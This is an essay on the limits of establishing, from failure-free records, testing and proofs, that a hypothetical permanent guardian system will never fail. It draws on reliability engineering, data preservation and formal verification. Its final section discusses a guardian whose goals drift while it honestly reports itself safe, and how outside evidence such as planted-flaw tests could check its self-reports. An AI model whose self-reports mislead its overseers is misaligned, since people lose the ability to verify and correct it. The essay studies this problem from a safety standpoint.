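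In the eighteenth century the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out how far a record alone can predict the future. Suppose that a guardian has the same unknown chance p of failing in every century, and that every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand. The chance of surviving n centuries is the average of (1 − p)ⁿ over all those values, which is 1/(n + 1). A guardian that has already survived n centuries therefore has this chance of surviving m more:

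(n + 1)/(n + m + 1).

When m is 1, this gives Laplace's rule of succession: after n centuries without a failure, the chance of failing in the next one is 1/(n + 2). For a guardian that has gone a million years, or 10,000 centuries, without a failure, the chance is about 1 in 10,000.

Under Laplace's rule of succession, a guardian that has run for n years without failing has a slightly better than even chance of lasting another n years. With a clean record of a million years, its chance of lasting another billion is about 0.1%. For a 90% chance of lasting another billion, it would need a clean record of nine billion years. The predicted annual failure rate falls as 1/n, and the sum of 1/n diverges, so under this rule no finite clean record gives a guardian any chance of lasting forever.

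Laplace's own example was the sunrise. He calculated that if the Sun had risen every day for 5,000 years, the odds were about 1,826,200 to 1 that it would rise tomorrow. By the same rule, the Sun has only even odds of rising every day for the next 5,000 years. But Laplace wrote that the odds are far better for someone who understands what makes the days and seasons regular.

The rule also depends on a pessimistic starting assumption, since it gives a new guardian a 50% chance of failing in its first century. If the rule is applied to days instead of centuries, it gives the guardian only a 1 in 36,526 chance of surviving its first century. After a long record without failure, the choice of period hardly matters.

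In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) looked for a starting assumption that would represent complete ignorance. One candidate, which treats every tenfold range of failure rates as equally likely with no lower limit, gives no usable prediction when the system has never failed. They then treated all failure rates as equally likely, which they admit is unrealistic, and found the same even odds that a system with no failures so far will run for as long again without one.

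None of this changes the guardian's true hazard rate. A guardian with a true rate of 1 in 10,000 per century has a 90% chance of reaching 100,000 years without a failure, so it and a guardian with a true rate of one in a trillion per century will probably both have clean records by then. The rule then gives the same estimate for both, 1 in 1,002 per century, which is too high in each case.

### If a perfect guardian is possible

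Laplace's starting assumption gives no weight to a failure rate of exactly zero. Suppose instead that there is a 1% chance that the guardian can never fail, and that otherwise every failure rate is equally likely. After 10,000 clean years, the chance that it can never fail rises to about 50%, and after a million years to 99%. The predicted failure rate after n clean years now falls roughly as 1/n², so its sum over all years is finite.

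This inference from a clean record to permanence works only because most of the imperfect guardians in the example fail quickly. If every imperfect guardian had a failure rate of one in a million per century, 99% of them would also have a clean record after a million years. The chance that the guardian is perfect would rise only from 1% to 1.01%.

Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, calculated the worst-case chance that software with no failures so far will continue to run without one. They start with a probability that the software has no dangerous faults, then choose the failure rate for faulty software that makes the prediction as bad as possible. If the initial probability of no dangerous faults is 50%, a year without failures gives at least an 80% chance of another. If it is 90%, the chance is over 95%. By the same formula, an initial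 probability of 1% guarantees only an 18% chance.

The further ahead the prediction goes, the closer the worst-case chance of survival falls back to the probability people initially gave to the guardian being perfect, though never below that probability. So to be 90% confident that a guardian will last forever, people would need to be about 90% confident that it is perfect for some reason other than its record, unless they could rule out imperfect guardians having very low failure rates.

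### Testing for one failure in a billion hours

Aircraft engineers have faced a milder version of this problem. A common requirement is that a critical system have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of such a failure over 30 years.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated how long it would take to test a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. A single copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait for the first failure would be about 114 years.

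A guardian with a 90% chance of lasting a billion years needs a failure rate of about 10⁻⁸ per century, which is about 88,000 times lower than one failure per billion hours. To show with 95% confidence that a constant failure rate is below r, a test must run for about 3/r without a failure, because a system with a rate of r would have only a 5% chance of running that long without a failure. The table applies this to three targets.

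| Target failure rate | Test time with one copy | Test time with 10,000 copies | Copies needed to finish in a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion per hour | 340,000 years | 34 years | 3,400 |
| 10⁻⁸ per century | 30 billion years | 3 million years | 300 million |
| 10⁻¹³ per century | 3 × 10¹⁵ years | 3 × 10¹¹ years | 3 × 10¹³ |

Even testing 300 million guardians for a century would not show that the failure rate is low enough. If their goals drifted slowly and became dangerous only after a thousand years, all of them would pass the test. Butler and Finelli note that a failure rate that changes over time needs even more testing, because engineers have to measure it at each age.

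Fixing faults during the test does not shorten it enough. Butler and Finelli studied six experimental programs whose failure rates had fallen as programmers removed bugs, and assumed the trend would continue. To reach the aircraft target, the programmers would have to wait between 45,000 and 680,000 years before the last bug they needed to remove appeared. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

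A repair can also introduce a new fault that is worse than the old one. Littlewood and Strigini argue that the only way to rule this out by observation is to run the repaired program for a long time without a failure. A guardian that rewrote itself every year would therefore never have more than a year of direct evidence about its current version. Its earlier rewrites would provide indirect evidence, but by the rule of succession, even after a thousand safe rewrites the chance that the next one is unsafe is still about 1 in 1,000.

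Simulation can speed up some tests enormously. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives one input a month and a computer can test ten inputs a second, the million-year test takes 16 days. If a guardian makes 100 critical decisions per century, it would make 30 billion in 30 billion years. A thousand computers, each working at that speed, could test them all in about five weeks.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that cheap computing has made far longer tests possible. But they point out that the main doubt is then about the test itself, including whether the program that marks the answers is correct. For a guardian, the testers would have to know which of 30 billion decisions would eventually lead to a catastrophe. The tests would also have to include the rare situations the guardian would face over a billion years, in about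 the right proportions.

Littlewood and Strigini argued in 1993 that even if engineers built extremely reliable software, "we would not know of our achievement" until after a very great deal of use. They did not claim that building it is impossible. Strong confidence beforehand has to come mostly from something other than a record of failure-free operation. In one of their examples, an observer who sees 1,000 hours without a failure can conclude that the system has an even chance of lasting a million hours only if they gave it a 46% chance before the test began.

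### Keeping a petabyte for a century

David Rosenthal of Stanford University Libraries found the same difficulty in a much simpler task, storing data without changing it. In *Bit Preservation* (2008), he asked what it would take to have a 50% chance of keeping a petabyte intact for a century. If each bit flips at random at a constant rate, the bits must have a half-life of 8 × 10¹⁷ years, about 60 million times the age of the universe.

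To test this in a year, a buyer could fill a thousand such systems and then check every bit. If the systems were just good enough, all thousand together would produce only a handful of errors, too few to measure the error rate well. In his later article *Keeping Bits Safe*, Rosenthal adds that storing that much data for a year would cost ten times as much as the system the buyer wanted to test. He calls bit preservation "in a very specific sense an unsolvable problem", because no affordable experiment could confirm a solution in time to be useful.

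Sun Microsystems claimed that one of its storage products would run for an average of 2.4 million years before losing data. Rosenthal points out that ten machines could match this average if three lost data in the first year, four after 2.4 million years and three after 4.8 million. A guardian with an expected lifetime of a billion years could likewise have a 30% chance of failing almost immediately.

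Such figures come from models that leave out many of the ways real systems lose data. The models usually assume that disks fail independently and that the software has no bugs, and they do not account for careless operators or deliberate attacks. Rosenthal therefore treats their results as the lowest loss rate anyone should expect. The same caution applies to the earlier calculation in which five copies, repaired daily, kept a petabyte for a billion years with a 0.003% chance of error.

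Measurements support Rosenthal's view. In a test at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, about one byte in a billion was permanently corrupted within six months, and the storage systems gave no warning. Rosenthal calculated that such systems would have to be at least a billion times better to meet his target.

### A backup that may be perfect

If testing cannot establish a very low failure rate, builders could try to prove that some part of the guardian never fails. Littlewood and Rushby (2012) studied this idea in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, after one of them had worked on the safety assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear plant with two separate systems that can shut down the reactor. The main system has about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody thought it plausible to claim that it had no faults. The backup is much simpler and does not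 depend on software.

Call the main system A and the backup B. Let p(A) be the chance that A fails when the reactor needs to shut down, and p(B) the chance that B is imperfect, meaning that it has any dangerous fault at all. Both systems can fail together only if A fails and B is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst, that an imperfect B always fails when A does. Whether B is imperfect is settled once for all emergencies, so it says nothing about whether A will fail in this one. The chance that both fail is therefore at most

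p(A) × p(B).

The failure probabilities of two ordinary systems cannot be multiplied in this way, because a situation that is hard for one is often hard for the other. A perfect backup avoids this problem because it handles every situation.

In the example, A fails once in 1,000 emergencies and B has a 1% chance of being imperfect, which gives a joint risk of at most 1 in 100,000 per emergency. The example adds another 1 in 100,000 for mistakes that affect both systems, such as a wrong idea of when the reactor is in danger, for a total of 2 in 100,000. If a guardian with this design faced one emergency per century, its estimated risk would be 2,000 times the target of 10⁻⁸.

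Over many emergencies, however, the product greatly understates the value of the possibility that B is perfect. An independent risk of 1 in 100,000 in each emergency would almost certainly cause a failure within a million emergencies. But if B is perfect, it will never fail, and apart from shared mistakes, the chance that the two systems ever fail together is at most 1%, however many emergencies they face.

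Shared flaws matter more over the same period. Suppose there is a 1% chance that A and B share a flaw that appears in one emergency in 1,000. This possibility adds only 1 in 100,000 to the risk in a single emergency, but nearly 1% over a million emergencies. The builders of a permanent guardian would have to know the chance that any shared flaw exists, even one that might stay hidden for millions of years.

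A guardian's designers would also need a backup simple enough to be perfect. A reactor's backup has a narrow task because shutting down the reactor makes it safe. A guardian's backup might have to recognise every plan that would harm people and then protect them without the main system. If it could only switch the guardian off, it would protect people from the guardian but leave them exposed to the threats the guardian was meant to stop.

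### What proofs have guaranteed

Programmers can prove mathematically that software does exactly what its specification requires, which is called formal verification. Two well-known examples of verified software are CompCert, which translates programs written in the language C into machine instructions, and seL4, the small core of an operating system. Unlike a test, which tries particular inputs, such a proof covers every input the specification allows.

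The proofs have held up well under testing. The seL4 project cites a study in which researchers tested C compilers with automatically generated programs. After about six years of computer time, they had found no errors in the middle stages of CompCert, though they found some in those of every other compiler they tested. The errors they found in earlier versions of CompCert were in parts the proof did not cover.

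Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* reports that, on two types of processor, the proofs extend from seL4's source code to the instructions the machine runs. According to an older list of caveats from seL4, the proofs don't cover the code that starts the machine or manages its fast temporary memory. Devices that can write directly to memory could also break the guarantees. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* says their software must be verified or have a verified component check what it does.

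seL4's *What the Proof Implies* asks whether the software has zero bugs and answers, "Yes, of course, and no, of course not." Another proof shows that seL4 does not leak secrets between programs through any channel in its model of the hardware, but the developers know that real hardware has other channels. In 2018, for example, researchers revealed that common processors could leak secrets through traces left by instructions they had run ahead of time. The theorem was still correct, but its model left out this behavior.

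Specifications can be wrong too. Littlewood and Rushby describe an Airbus A340 that lost power in two engines on a flight from Hong Kong to London in 2005. There was plenty of fuel in other tanks, but the computer in charge of moving it, which had been rated the healthier of two, could not send commands to the pumps. A separate device could detect low fuel, but the warning system discarded its signal unless both computers had failed. The designers had specified the wrong way to judge a computer's health, and a proof that each part met its specification would not have revealed the mistake.

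A guardian's specification would be much harder to write than a fuel system's. "Keep people safe" would need a precise meaning that still held after people and their surroundings had changed for millions of years. A proof about a fixed part of the guardian could permanently remove one source of risk, but it would not show that the part was enough to protect anyone. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody was collecting figures on how often "proved" properties turn out to be false, so there was little basis for estimating the remaining doubt.

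### Errors in the argument itself

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that any calculation of a tiny risk gives the risk only if the argument behind it is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A).

In one example, a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is, the overall risk is about one in a million, nearly all of it from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

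The same numbers would raise a guardian's estimated risk in its first century from 10⁻⁸ to about 10⁻⁶. This barely lowers its chance of lasting a billion years, because doubt about the argument, like other uncertainty about the rate, applies only once and not in every century. If the argument is sound, the guardian has a 90% chance of lasting that long. A 1 in 1,000 chance of a fatal flaw in the argument lowers this by only about a tenth of a percentage point. People therefore do not need to be 99.999999% sure of the argument, since even 99% would be ample.

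It is less clear that anyone could reach even 99% confidence. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals. Serious flaws must be more common than that, because many never lead to a retraction. The literature on permanent survival also contains mistakes, such as the failure rate that Thorstad printed slightly too low. If each simple calculation has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, an argument with 1,000 such calculations has a 63% chance of containing at least one mistake, though many mistakes would be harmless.

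Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations. Computers can check the calculations, but the theory or the model may still be inadequate. Suppose the theory has a 99% chance of being adequate, the model has a 90% chance if the theory is adequate, and the calculations have a 99.9% chance of being correct. The argument then has an 89% chance of being sound. If any flaw in the argument meant that the guardian was certain to fail, the guardian's chance of lasting a billion years would be about 80% instead of 90%.

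A second argument helps if it does not share the weaknesses of the first. If two independent arguments each have a 10% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is only 1%. Two arguments that rely on the same definition of harm to people would offer much less protection, because a mistake in that definition would undermine both.

### Whether a guardian could know its own rate

A guardian could have much better evidence about its failure rate than its makers. It could inspect all of its code, record every near miss, simulate emergencies and write proofs too long for any person to write. Its makers would have to decide whether to switch it on before it had any operating record.

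Littlewood and Rushby distinguish "uncertainty in the world" from "uncertainty about the world". Nobody can predict the next toss of a fair coin, but enough tosses will show whether the coin is fair. More evidence would similarly help a guardian estimate its failure rate, but the rate would fall only if the guardian used what it learned to remove a danger.

But the guardian would have to rely on its own judgement to check whether that judgement was sound. Ord and colleagues note that no argument can fully allow for the possibility that it is flawed, because doing so requires a further argument at a higher level. A guardian whose goals had drifted would judge itself by its new goals, and could honestly report that nothing was wrong.

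The guardian's own report that it is safe would be useful evidence only if a flawed guardian was likely to report something different. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the guardian has a fatal flaw, and that a sound guardian always reports that it is safe. Such a report would lower the chance of a flaw to 0.9% if a flawed guardian would report the same thing 90% of the time, but to 0.01% if it would do so only 1% of the time. People would need evidence from outside the guardian to tell which case applied, such as whether earlier versions with deliberately planted flaws had reported that they were safe.

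A proof is easier to trust than a report, because a small program can check a long proof without relying on whoever wrote it. People could accept a proof from a guardian they did not fully trust if they trusted the checker. They would still have to decide for themselves whether the theorem described the protection they wanted, and whether its assumptions would hold for as long as they needed the guardian.
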